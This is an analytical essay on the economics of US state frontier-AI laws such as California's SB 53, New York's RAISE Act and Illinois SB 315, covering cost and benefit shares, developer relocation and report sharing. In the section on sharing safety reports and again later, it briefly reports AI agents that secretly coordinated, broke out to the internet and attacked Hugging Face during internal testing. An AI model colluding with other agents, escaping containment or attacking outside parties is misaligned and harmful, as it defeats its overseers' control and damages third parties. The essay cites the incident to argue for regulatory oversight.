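Brandeis assumed that an experiment in one state poses no risk to the others. Chilson and Stout objected that a state's AI rules impose costs outside that state. Chilson compared this to fumes escaping a laboratory hood.

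Cai and Treisman's model includes a case like this. Suppose harm from each trial leaks into every other state and lowers its payoff by c. A state that waits and copies now gets δqγS − c, which is 4 − c in the numerical example. It learns as much as it would without the leak, and it still gains from the first trial as long as c is less than 4.

Chilson and Stout are right, though, that the state running the trial ignores c, so it goes ahead whether the leak is 1 or 10. Leakage also reduces the number of trials worth having. A second trial added 97 to the national total before leakage was counted, but now it is worthwhile only if c is below about 2. In Cai and Treisman's model, a national government would prevent many of the trials with large leaks, and the country would be better off.

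Their model leaves out another kind of spillover. When developers follow one state's testing rule everywhere, other states can no longer serve as comparisons. If two states try different rules and a developer follows both everywhere, it is hard to tell which rule made the difference. The experiment then teaches less, even if the rules cost outsiders nothing. Catastrophes are also too rare for researchers to compare states by counting them, so they would have to rely on signs such as incidents or weaknesses found in testing.

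Much of what lawmakers need to know is about government, such as whether state officials can understand a developer's safety report, whether a legal definition covers the right companies, and whether employees use a whistleblower channel. States can learn these things from their own experience, even when developers behave the same way everywhere. They can also run clean experiments on rules that a developer can limit to one state, such as notices and age checks. Lawmakers can therefore learn a lot from state experiments about how to run a regulator and handle everyday harms, but much less about which testing rule makes a model safer.

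### Sharing safety reports

A state's experience is useful to other states only if they can see it, and some of the most important information about frontier AI is confidential. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulation.

Narayan begins with the risk from unreleased models, which developers sometimes run internally with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards turned off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A state that examined models only once they went on sale would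 miss an incident like this.

In theory, sharing has a drawback. As in the example above, a state that can learn more from its neighbor's trial has less reason to run its own. For safety reports, this is mostly good, because a second state that demanded the same report from the same developer would learn nothing new and would make the developer file twice. States would do better to share the report and work on questions that nobody has asked yet.

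Sharing reports is less useful for showing which laws work. Officials in Ohio can learn about a model from a report on a dangerous incident, but not whether New York's rule made the developer more careful. To learn that, states would also have to share how they used the reports, what the developers left out, and what changed afterwards. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely, and developers may write less candidly if they expect fifty governments to read what they send to one.

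## Whether a state would regulate too little or too much

Critics of state AI laws are probably right that most of the cost falls on people in other states. That doesn't show that states regulate too much, because most of the benefit may go to people in other states as well. Whether a state regulates too much or too little depends on whether its share of the benefit is larger or smaller than its share of the cost.

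### A test based on shares

Suppose a rule would bring the country a benefit of B at a cost of C. A state whose residents receive a share b of the benefit and pay a share c of the cost will adopt the rule when bB is greater than cC, or

B/C > c/b

The country gains from any rule whose total benefits exceed its total costs. If a state's share of the benefits equals its share of the costs, it will adopt exactly those rules, however small the shares are. If its share of the costs is larger, it will reject some rules that would help the country, and if its share of the costs is smaller, it will adopt some that would harm the country.

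The table gives four cases in which California receives 12 percent of the benefit.

| National benefit and cost | California's share of the cost | Benefit and cost to Californians | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 60 | 12% | 12 and 7.2 | Adopts a good rule |
| 100 and 60 | 30% | 12 and 18 | Rejects a good rule |
| 60 and 100 | 12% | 7.2 and 12 | Rejects a bad rule |
| 60 and 100 | 5% | 7.2 and 5 | Adopts a bad rule |

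If California bears 30 percent of a rule's cost, it rejects any rule worth less than 2.5 times its total cost. If it bears 5 percent, it accepts any rule worth more than 42 percent of the total cost. California accepts a rule worth ten times its cost in either case, so its share of the cost matters mainly when a rule's benefits and costs are closer.

### California's shares

For a catastrophe that could strike anywhere, California's share of the benefit is roughly its share of the population, or 12 percent. If the damage is mainly to businesses, as in a large cyberattack, the state's share of national output, about 14 percent, is a better guide.

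The cost share is harder to work out, because the developer that pays for a test may not bear the cost in the end. It can charge users more or give them a worse product, accept lower profits, or hold down pay and hiring. So we need to know how the burden divides among users, owners and staff, and how many of each live in California.

Users live all over the country. CHIP50's *AI across America* (2025), a report on a 50-state survey by several universities, found that half of American adults used at least one major AI tool, as did at least 40 percent of adults in every state except West Virginia. Even if 60 percent of Californians used one, they would make up only about 14 percent of American users.

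Staff are much more concentrated, since several of the largest developers are headquartered in or near San Francisco. Ownership is in between. Many founders and early employees with large stakes live in California, but anyone with a retirement fund probably owns a little of Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company.

California's budget gives some idea of its residents' financial stake in these companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Stock Gains Boost California Revenue by $11 Billion* (2025) attributed about $11 billion of state tax collections to the rise in AI stocks. That equals about 7 percent of the $152.4 billion in income tax that the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Initial Comments on the Governor's May Revision* (2026) expected for fiscal year 2025–26. The office, which advises the legislature on the budget, has also said that income tax, driven by enthusiasm about AI and the accompanying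 stock market boom, accounted for an entire upgrade of its near-term revenue forecast.

California's expected extra tax revenue comes mostly from individuals. The state's Department of Finance raised its income tax forecast by $36.7 billion over several years but its corporation tax forecast by only $1.7 billion, excluding a change in how some businesses pay. Share listings by AI companies could add billions more. Stanciuc (2026), in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs*, explains that the windfall may disappoint because some employees have already sold shares or paid tax on them, and rich shareholders can borrow against their holdings instead of selling.

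The state also stands to lose a lot if the boom ends. In *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, Yu (2026) reports that state analysts warned the deficit could reach $35 billion a year by 2028–29 if the AI economy crashes in 2027. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) discusses the risk from the stock market before it explains its forecast.

These sums raise California's cost share less than they seem. When a Californian's shares lose $100 in value, the state tax on that $100 is part of the loss, so we shouldn't count it again. The federal government loses tax on it too, which spreads some of the loss to other states. And a crash in AI stocks would cost California far more than a rule on testing would. But a governor with a deficit to close may care more about a dollar the state loses in revenue than a dollar a shareholder loses, and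 so may act as if the state's cost share were higher than it is.

The next table gives rough estimates of this for the three states with frontier AI laws. The benefit shares are proportional to population. The shares of owners and staff are guesses. In one case, users bear 80 percent of the cost, owners 15 percent and staff 5 percent. In the other, users bear 20 percent, owners 60 percent and staff 20 percent.

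| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benefit | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of users | 14% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of owners (guess) | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| Share of staff (guess) | 70% | 5% | 1% |
| Cost share if users pay most | 18% | 7% | 4% |
| Cost share if owners and staff pay most | 32% | 8% | 3% |
| B/C needed if users pay most | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| B/C needed if owners and staff pay most | 2.65 | 1.37 | 0.85 |

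On these numbers, California is more likely to regulate catastrophic risks too little than too much. The guesses could be well off and this would still be true. California would regulate too much only if it bore less than 12 percent of the cost, which is its share of the benefit. But Californians are probably at least 12 percent of American users and surely a larger share of the owners and staff. Thierer and Frazier are right that most of the cost, perhaps 70 to 80 percent, falls outside the state, but so does 88 percent of the benefit.

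The error may be small, though. In the earlier example, where a unit of safety cost 6, California chose 50 units because it paid the whole cost, while 94 would have been best for the country. If it paid only 18 to 32 percent of the cost, it would choose 84 to 91 units, and the country would get about 99 percent of the possible gain. The error is much larger when safety is expensive. If each unit cost 30 and California paid 30 percent, it would choose 25 units when 70 would be best, and the country would get only 59 percent of the possible gain. So we should expect California to pass cheap rules about as readily as it should, but to be too reluctant to pass expensive ones. The veto of SB 1047 and the passage of a milder law a year later are at least consistent with this.

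The answer changes if much of the benefit stays in California. Suppose a rule makes chatbots follow an idea of fairness that is more popular in California than elsewhere. It brings the country a benefit of 60, half of it in California, and costs 100, of which Californians pay 20 percent. The state compares its own benefit of 30 with its own cost of 20 and adopts the rule, even though it costs the country 40 more than it is worth. The complaint that states export costs is therefore a good one for rules like this, though it is weak for rules against engineered pandemics.

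### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have fewer developers to lose, so their cost shares are closer to their benefit shares. This helps with a puzzle from the discussion of spillovers, which predicted that a state with less than 6 percent of the benefit would do nothing. That prediction assumed that the state bore the whole cost of its rule. If Illinois gets 4 percent of the benefit and bears 3 or 4 percent of the cost, its incentives are nearly right, though they lean slightly towards regulating too much.

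It is harder to tell whether New York would regulate too little or too much. Its financial industry and wealthy residents may own a large share of the AI companies. If so, the state would be a little too cautious, though less so than California.

Illinois also has the most demanding of the three laws in one respect, because it requires independent audits. No other American jurisdiction does, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne 2026). The shares would predict this, since Illinois has few developers. But this is only one law, and Illinois may have added audits just because California and New York had already covered the rest. If so, its decision was narrower than the table suggests, since it had to compare only the extra benefit of audits with their extra cost.

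### What a frontier law costs a developer

Nobody seems to have published a measured cost of complying with SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Two forecasts cover the paperwork, and both predict a small burden.

In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, proposed that companies training the largest models or owning the largest computing clusters report every quarter on their plans and answer questions about security and safety tests. BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together and that the rule would cover between zero and 15 of them. That would be about 330 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each for five.

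Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, got higher numbers by asking several leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law was. The models read the bill as it stood in June 2025, when it still required yearly outside audits, so the final law may well take less time to comply with. A language model's guess about a developer's workload is also weak evidence, though Rinehart thinks official forecasts of what AI bills cost may be too low.

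Even the highest estimate, 2,810 hours, is small for companies of this size. At $300 an hour, that is about $840,000. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts individual frontier training programs this year in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so the paperwork would cost less than half a percent of a $200 million program. If all fifty states passed unrelated laws of this kind, a developer would need about 70 full-time employees in the first year and would spend about $42 million. Such a patchwork would be a real expense and a poor use of people who understand AI safety.

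Complying with the three existing state laws costs less than complying with three unrelated ones would, because a developer can reuse much of its work from one state in the others. Dunne finds that the laws share the same scope, definitions and core duties, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* reports that New York's governor brought the final version of that state's law closer to California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. If states could push most of the cost onto outsiders and cared about nothing else, more of the strict bills would probably have passed.

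Counting hours leaves out what may be the largest cost. According to a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the main long-run cost of state AI rules is the products and inventions that never appear. The point is sound, and this cost could be far larger than that of the paperwork. If a new model is worth $2 billion a year to its users and a rule delays it by a month, users lose about $167 million, or roughly 200 times Rinehart's highest estimate at $300 an hour. A law like SB 1047, which could have stopped a release, might cause such a delay, but a law that only makes developers publish their safety plans is unlikely to.

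But if lost products are the main cost, it falls mostly on users, who live everywhere. California would bear about 14 percent of that cost, close to its share of the benefit, so it would have little reason to regulate too little or too much. Cato's argument gives legislators a reason to set a high bar for AI rules, but a much weaker reason to think Congress would weigh the costs better than California would. Either legislature might still overlook lost products because nobody can see them.

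### The estimate of $98 billion to $112 billion

Much larger numbers appear in the debate. Stout, arguing for a moratorium on state AI laws, wrote that the lack of a uniform privacy law could cost $98 billion to $112 billion a year in extra compliance, and warned that AI might follow the same path. The figure comes from ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, which estimated it in four steps:

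1. ITIF counted how many of 15 kinds of privacy restriction each state had passed between 2003 and 2021, giving each kind the same weight.
2. To each state's count it added the restrictions passed by other states, scaled down by those states' shares of the nation's retail, finance and advertising industries.
3. It multiplied the result by a measure of how much each industry relies on data, based on software spending per worker.
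4. It compared these scores with industry profits. On average, one more restriction went with profits 0.39 percent lower.

Because California's main privacy law added ten restrictions, ITIF estimated its yearly cost as 3.9 percent of the $1.19 trillion in profits earned by the state's private industries, or $46 billion. It estimated that the law cost businesses in other states another $32 billion. ITIF then considered a scenario in which all fifty states passed privacy laws over 15 years, some strict and some mild. Other states' laws would cost businesses $98 billion a year by the fifth year, when 32 states would have laws, and $112 billion a year by the fifteenth.

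The weakest part of the estimate is the cost that crosses state lines, which is the part Stout uses. ITIF didn't measure it. The comparison with profits produced a single number for home-state and out-of-state restrictions combined, which ITIF then split using the weights in the second step. ITIF says it had to use such proxies because it found no public data on trade between states by industry, or on how many businesses operate in several states. The comparison also adjusts for the year, the industry and the size of each state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states. If industries in strict states were less profitable for some unrelated reason, the estimate would wrongly count the lower profits as a cost of privacy law.

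ITIF treated an initial cost as a yearly one when it checked its $46 billion estimate against a $55 billion figure from a study for California's attorney general and took the similarity as a sign of accuracy. In that study, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019) gave $55 billion as the total initial cost of complying. They called it a back-of-the-envelope figure and probably an upper bound, because it relied on a survey of companies with at least 500 employees, while nearly 99 percent of California's businesses are smaller. If companies pay most of that money once, the study implies a yearly cost far below ITIF's.

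The figure covers everything that other states' laws cost a business, including output lost because companies can use less data, although Stout describes it as the cost of a lack of uniformity. A single federal law would save only the duplicated costs, unless it was also weaker than the state laws.

Very little of this applies to frontier AI. Privacy laws cover many businesses, and ITIF put $20 billion to $23 billion of the out-of-state cost on small ones. New York's frontier law exempts companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models, and imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If eight developers had to pay $98 billion a year, each would pay over $12 billion, many times what a training program costs.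 The general point that differing laws make companies repeat the same legal work does still apply.

ITIF's breakdown of who pays is more useful than its total. ITIF estimates that Californians pay 59 percent of the cost of their state's privacy law. If they also received nearly all the benefit, the state would pass any privacy law whose total benefit exceeded about 59 percent of its total cost, and would therefore regulate too much. If they paid the same share but received only 12 percent of the benefit, as for a pandemic risk, the state would reject any rule whose total benefit was less than about five times its total cost. The critics' own estimate can therefore imply that a state would regulate privacy too much and catastrophic risk too little.

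A more recent estimate has similar problems. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, said that under rules like Colorado's the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. They took another group's projection that Colorado's law would cut productivity there by 1 percent and applied it to the whole country. Colorado's law dealt with discrimination by automated systems and applied to ordinary businesses that use AI. Because the estimate applies one rule everywhere, it measures the cost of a strict rule, whoever adopts it, and not the cost of differing rules.

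### How much preferences differ between states

Oates argues for local choice because preferences differ from place to place. Those differences matter mainly for harms that stay within a state, since Texas and Vermont can't have separate levels of pandemic risk.

Even for local harms, small differences in preferences hardly matter. Suppose a unit of protection against a local harm costs 6, and the average state values it at 100 − q, as in the earlier example. Half the states value each unit at 10 more than that and half at 10 less. If Congress gives every state the average amount, the country loses only about 1 percent of the net benefit it would get if each state chose its own amount. If the difference is 30 instead of 10, the country loses about 9 percent, because the loss grows with the square of the difference.

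Polls suggest that Americans differ fairly little on whether to regulate AI. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, voters largely agreed that AI needs regulation, but about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

Gaps between the parties also shrink when we compare states, because every state has many voters from both. In a survey in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50 percent of employed Democrats and 32 percent of employed Republicans worried about losing their jobs or some of their hours to AI. If Democrats outnumber Republicans three to two in one state and Republicans outnumber Democrats three to two in another, the 18-point gap between the parties shrinks to less than 4 points between the states.

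Surveys in Republican states show similar results. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports a survey of almost 6,200 people nationally and in six states, five of them Republican. Nationally, 71 percent of voters had a negative view of how AI will affect society. The institute favors a cautious approach to AI, and part of its survey compared strongly worded messages, so its results may overstate the opposition. But *Ohioans don't want AI to control us* (King and Gavazzi, 2026) reports a similar finding from a survey of 501 adults in Ohio. People across the political spectrum wanted to use AI but regulate it.

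None of these polls measures how much people would pay for safety, or how long they would wait for a better model. Two states could agree that regulation is urgent and still disagree about an audit that delays a product by three months. So the polls are better evidence that Americans share a worry than that they would choose the same rule.

The spring 2025 CHIP50 survey is the best source on differences between states, since it reached nearly 21,000 people across all fifty. Northeastern Global News' *Half of US adults now use AI* reports that opinions on regulation varied by state, but not along party lines. People in Missouri and Washington were the most concerned about too little oversight, and people in New York and Tennessee were the most worried about government going too far. With about 420 respondents in an average state, each state's result could easily be off by 5 points. Some states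 would rank at the top and bottom by chance even if all fifty had identical opinions.

State laws differ more than opinions do and follow party lines more closely. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states lead on AI legislation. The Trump administration draws a similar contrast when it defends preemption by pointing to "woke" laws in Democratic states, including the RAISE Act, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026).

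New York has a frontier AI law even though polls found people there among the most worried about overreach, while Missouri, where people were among the most worried about too little oversight, has none. We would not expect this pattern if state legislatures were tailoring AI rules to local tastes.

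## Whether developers can escape a state's rule by moving

The estimates of who pays for a state's rule assume that developers obey it. A developer might instead try to escape the rule by moving, and whether that works depends on what makes the rule apply.

### What makes each law apply

A state could tie an AI law to where a company has its headquarters, where it trains and runs its models, or where it offers them to users. None of the frontier laws is tied to a company's headquarters.

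SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in 2024, covered anyone who trained a large enough model, regardless of where their offices, training sites or customers were. Wiener's description of it as covering companies doing business in California reflected the limits of the state's power, since a court would not let California regulate a company with no connection to the state. The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), similarly defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model.

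New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Davis Wright Tremaine summarizes this as covering developers who make their models available in New York, but a lab or data center there would also be enough to bring a model under the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this condition could help the law survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits how far states can burden trade with other states.

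Illinois uses nearly the same words. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of SB 315 that one chamber sent to the other, those words appear only in a section that requires large developers to register. But the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) treats them as a condition for the whole signed law.

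| Law | What brings a developer under it | What it would take to get out |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training a covered model | Cutting the ties that give California power over the company |
| SB 53 | Training, or starting to train, a frontier model | The same |
| RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating the model at least partly in New York | Keeping the model's development, users and operation out of New York |
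| Illinois SB 315 | Developing, deploying or operating a model at least partly in Illinois | Keeping all three out of Illinois |

The location of a company's headquarters has little effect on whether a state's rule covers it. Microsoft has been based in Washington State for decades, yet Brookings counted it among the companies that California's SB 53 covers. New York's registration form is also apparently designed to include developers based elsewhere, since it has separate entries for a company's principal place of business and any offices in New York.

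Moving only on paper would not help either. SB 1047 directed courts to disregard a company's legal structure if its affiliates had organized themselves to avoid liability unreasonably. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't fall below that threshold by putting its California business in a small subsidiary.

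### Why a rule on sales removes the gain from moving

Suppose a state's rule costs a developer $20 million a year, and moving its staff out of the state would cost the equivalent of $15 million a year. If the rule covers only companies with offices in the state, the developer saves $5 million a year by leaving, and a neighboring state can attract it by having no rule. If the rule covers everyone who sells in the state, moving costs $15 million a year and saves nothing. To escape the rule, the developer would have to give up its customers in the state, who were worth $1,200 million a year in the earlier example of California.

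A rule on sales also ends the race in the two-state game. A state can no longer attract the developer by choosing lax rules, so the developer splits its operations evenly in every case. If the developer is worth 10, a strict state gets 9 and a lax state gets 5, whatever the other state does.

Smaller states are hard to give up too. On the same figures, Illinois would be worth roughly $400 million a year to the developer, while the highest forecast of the cost of paperwork under New York's law was about $840,000. Audits and delays would have to cost hundreds of times more than that before leaving Illinois made sense. Leaving a state would also lose the developer more business than the state's population suggests, because a bank with offices in all fifty states won't want an AI system that its Chicago staff can't use.

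The words "developed" and "operating" in the New York and Illinois laws tie them partly to location. This makes no difference to a developer that already has users in both states, but it matters for a model with no outside users. New York's condition applies to each model separately, so a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only in its Texas offices seems to fall outside the law, even if the company sells other models in New York. If researchers in Manhattan helped to build the model, the law would apply. A developer that wanted to keep its internal models outside New York's law would therefore have a reason not to base researchers in the state.

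This gap matters because some of the most serious risks arise before release, as in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. SB 53's text has no such condition, and it requires large developers to send California summaries of how they assess the risks of internal use. New York's condition may protect its law in court, but it also lets developers avoid part of that law.

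SB 53's whistleblower protections probably also depend on where employees work. They are part of California's Labor Code, and courts usually presume that a state's employment law covers work done in that state. A company that moved its safety team to Austin might remove those employees from California's protection while remaining subject to the rest of the law.

Openly released models are the hardest case. Lofgren and Eshoo were right that Californians can download a model wherever its developer released it. The state can still sue a developer that runs a large business in California, but it can do very little about one that has no staff, assets or paying customers there.

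### The relocation argument in 2024

Opponents of SB 1047 made several different predictions about exit, and Wiener's reply answers some of them better than others.

OpenAI predicted in its letter of August 21, 2024 that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", but it never wrote that the company itself would leave. The letter also quoted a warning from Lofgren about companies. In her own letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren wrote that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California".

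Founders and investors were more worried about whether the state would attract new companies. Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) quotes a letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator, signed by more than 140 founders, which said the bill could "gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). The strongest forecast came from the consultancy Encina Advisors, which concluded that substantial parts of the state's AI-related industries would close or move away, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024).

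Senator Scott Wiener's office replied by repeating that the bill would still apply to companies that moved. It added that the technology industry had also threatened to leave over the state's privacy law but had not done so.

Wiener was right that developers could not escape the bill by incorporating elsewhere, but his reply did not address Lofgren's other prediction, about developers withholding models from California. Withholding a model would let a developer avoid at least some of the bill's duties, and the only question is whether that would be worth the lost sales.

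If California's rule made AI research less profitable everywhere, developers might hire fewer engineers, but they would have no reason to prefer one in Texas to one in San Francisco. Lofgren feared that liability would stop large developers from openly releasing models that start-ups build on. If it did, a start-up in Austin would lose access to those models just as one in Oakland would, so neither would gain by moving.

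Some people might have left anyway because they misunderstood the bill or disliked what it signaled about the state. In a 2024 letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener complained about what the two investment firms had been telling founders. A founder who wrongly believes that a rule applies only to California companies may well start a company elsewhere.

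The advantages that critics see in California also make a mass departure less likely. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), opponents called the state's technology economy "one of a kind" and pointed to its engineering talent to argue that it had a lot to lose. But if no other place has the same mix of people, moving away is expensive, and a company would accept a fairly costly rule before leaving.

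The legislature passed SB 1047 a week after OpenAI's letter, and Newsom's published reasons for vetoing it were mainly unrelated to developers leaving. So the episode is weak evidence that states soften their rules for fear of losing developers, though Newsom may still have had that fear.

### What developers have done

Nobody can check the forecasts about SB 1047 because the governor vetoed it, but we can see what happened under SB 53, a milder law. During the 2024 debate, OpenAI and Anthropic had their headquarters in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park. All four were still in those cities when SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

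That shows only that the prospect of the law did not drive them out. A research lab takes a long time to move, and a company that meant to grow elsewhere would probably start by hiring there instead of closing its California office. California's forecasters were still raising their income tax estimates in 2026, which we would not expect if AI staff were leaving in large numbers. This evidence is imperfect, because after employees leave, the state can still tax stock they earned while working there.

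Companies and their owners have mostly given reasons other than AI regulation for leaving a state or considering it. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, and he blamed a state law about schools and students' gender identity. A month later he endorsed SB 1047. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California while the state's attorney general was reviewing the company's plan to restructure, a review that concerned the duties of a charity. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the review that it would stay.

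In California, the effects of taxes are especially easy to confuse with those of AI rules. A proposed one-time tax of 5 percent on billionaires' wealth would apply to people who lived in the state on January 1, 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. Several billionaires moved themselves or their assets out of the state in the weeks before that date. The number of wealthy technology investors who left that winter would therefore be very weak evidence of SB 53's effect, and an investor's move to Florida does not relocate any researchers.

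Lawyers who advise developers don't seem to regard moving as a serious option. In July 2026, Latham & Watkins gave five pieces of advice on preparing for the Illinois law, such as finding an auditor early and watching for an equivalent federal standard. None was to leave Illinois or withhold models there.

New York's law and the first duties under Illinois's law take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's audits begin a year later. Illinois's registration could eventually provide better evidence of whether developers leave, because the bill required the state to publish a list of the large developers that have filed. If a company dropped off that list but still sold models elsewhere, that would be a fairly clear sign that it had withdrawn from Illinois.

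### Data centers are easier to move

Developers have put their computing sites far from their researchers. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using a large site in Abilene, Texas; xAI had one in Memphis; Amazon had built one for Anthropic in Indiana; and Meta was building one in Louisiana. A data center needs cheap land and a lot of electricity, but few workers. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission found in 2024 that a typical one employs about 50 people full-time.

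States compete for data centers mainly by exempting servers and other equipment from sales tax. Virginia's auditors put the cost of their state's exemption at $928 million in fiscal year 2023. Texas raised its estimate of the 2025 cost of its exemption from $130 million to about $1 billion. Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies, found in 2025 that at least ten states were each giving up more than $100 million a year.

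This looks much like the tax competition in economists' models. In a 2019 study, the Virginia auditors estimated that 90 percent of the investment by exempted companies would not have come to Virginia without the exemption. Offering it may have been wise for Virginia, but most of that investment would presumably have gone to another state, so the country gained much less than Virginia did. If the 90 percent estimate still held in 2023, Virginia also gave up about $93 million in tax revenue from companies that would have come anyway.

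Some states have begun to set conditions on data centers. In 2025 Minnesota ended its exemption for the electricity that data centers use. Ohio's regulators made new data centers in one utility's territory pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Texas passed a law that lets the grid operator cut off new large users in an emergency. One explanation, from Oates and Schwab's model, is that a state that loses money on each new arrival has a reason to make its other rules stricter. A simpler explanation is that voters are angry about electricity bills, and both may be true.

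This competition is over taxes and electricity, and it gives developers almost no way to avoid frontier AI laws. SB 53 covers OpenAI whether it trains a model in Abilene or in San Francisco. The New York and Illinois laws would cover a model running in a local data center, but they already cover any model with users in the state, so a developer with users there can't avoid them by running its models elsewhere.

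One duty in SB 1047 did concern the computing sites themselves, requiring operators of large clusters to check who their customers were and be able to shut down those customers' work. The duty was not limited to clusters in California, but the state would have found it hardest to enforce against an operator whose buildings and customers were all elsewhere. SB 53 dropped the duty. A rule on clusters is a much better candidate for federal law than a rule on developers that sell to the public, because a cluster can be almost anywhere.

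### Leaving the country

Developers could also try to escape a national rule, either by moving abroad or by no longer offering their models in the United States. But a company that moved its lab to London would still have to follow an American rule on models it sold to Americans, and it would lose far more revenue by leaving the American market than by leaving California's.

The best example of a developer withholding a model comes from Lofgren's letter. Meta had just decided not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union, which has more people than the United States. Lofgren blamed Europe's precautionary rules. Meta complained of unpredictable regulation, and its main difficulty was reportedly with privacy law on training data, not with the AI Act. Whichever law was responsible, the case shows that a developer may withhold a product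 even from a very large market.

Withholding these models also cost Meta unusually little. Meta gave them away, so it lost few direct sales, and it kept its profitable advertising business in Europe. In the earlier notation, P was small. A developer that charges for its models has much more to lose, so a strict rule is more likely to keep free models out of a market than paid ones.

Companies that sell access to their AI models have usually come back to markets they left over regulation. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023 after the privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy controls. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days, and OpenAI has since opened offices in several European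 cities.

A developer would have reason to move its research abroad only to escape rules on training or internal use, which it can't avoid by giving up customers. It would have to persuade hundreds of scarce researchers to emigrate, and it would still depend on American investors and on advanced chips whose export the US government controls.

A more realistic danger than relocation is that foreign developers gain ground on American ones. OpenAI argued in its letter that federal rules would help the country keep its lead over China. A single federal rule would save developers the cost of complying with several state laws, but a strict one would slow American companies as much as an equally strict state rule that they followed everywhere.

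Foreign models that anyone can download are also largely outside the control of both state and federal governments. The venture capital association NVCA (2024) warned that SB 1047 might leave Californians more vulnerable to models from outside the state's jurisdiction because it would restrict companies that could build defenses against them. A federal law would face the same objection about models from outside the country. Treaties and export controls on chips can help only before a model is public.

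## Whether California's AI rules have spread

SB 53 is the first frontier AI law that other states could copy and that developers could follow outside California. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since copied much of it. It is much harder to tell whether the law has changed how developers behave, because the largest had already promised most of what it requires.

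### The three laws

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Under the text that GovBuddy reproduces, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers ten topics, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The developer chooses the tests and the limits, and can change them if it publishes the revised framework and a reason within 30 days.

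When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It can do this in a model card, a technical document that companies usually publish with new models anyway. About every three months, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

New York and Illinois require nearly the same things.

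| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations in training | Same | Same |
| Revenue at which the main duties apply | Over $500 million a year | Same | Same |
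| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
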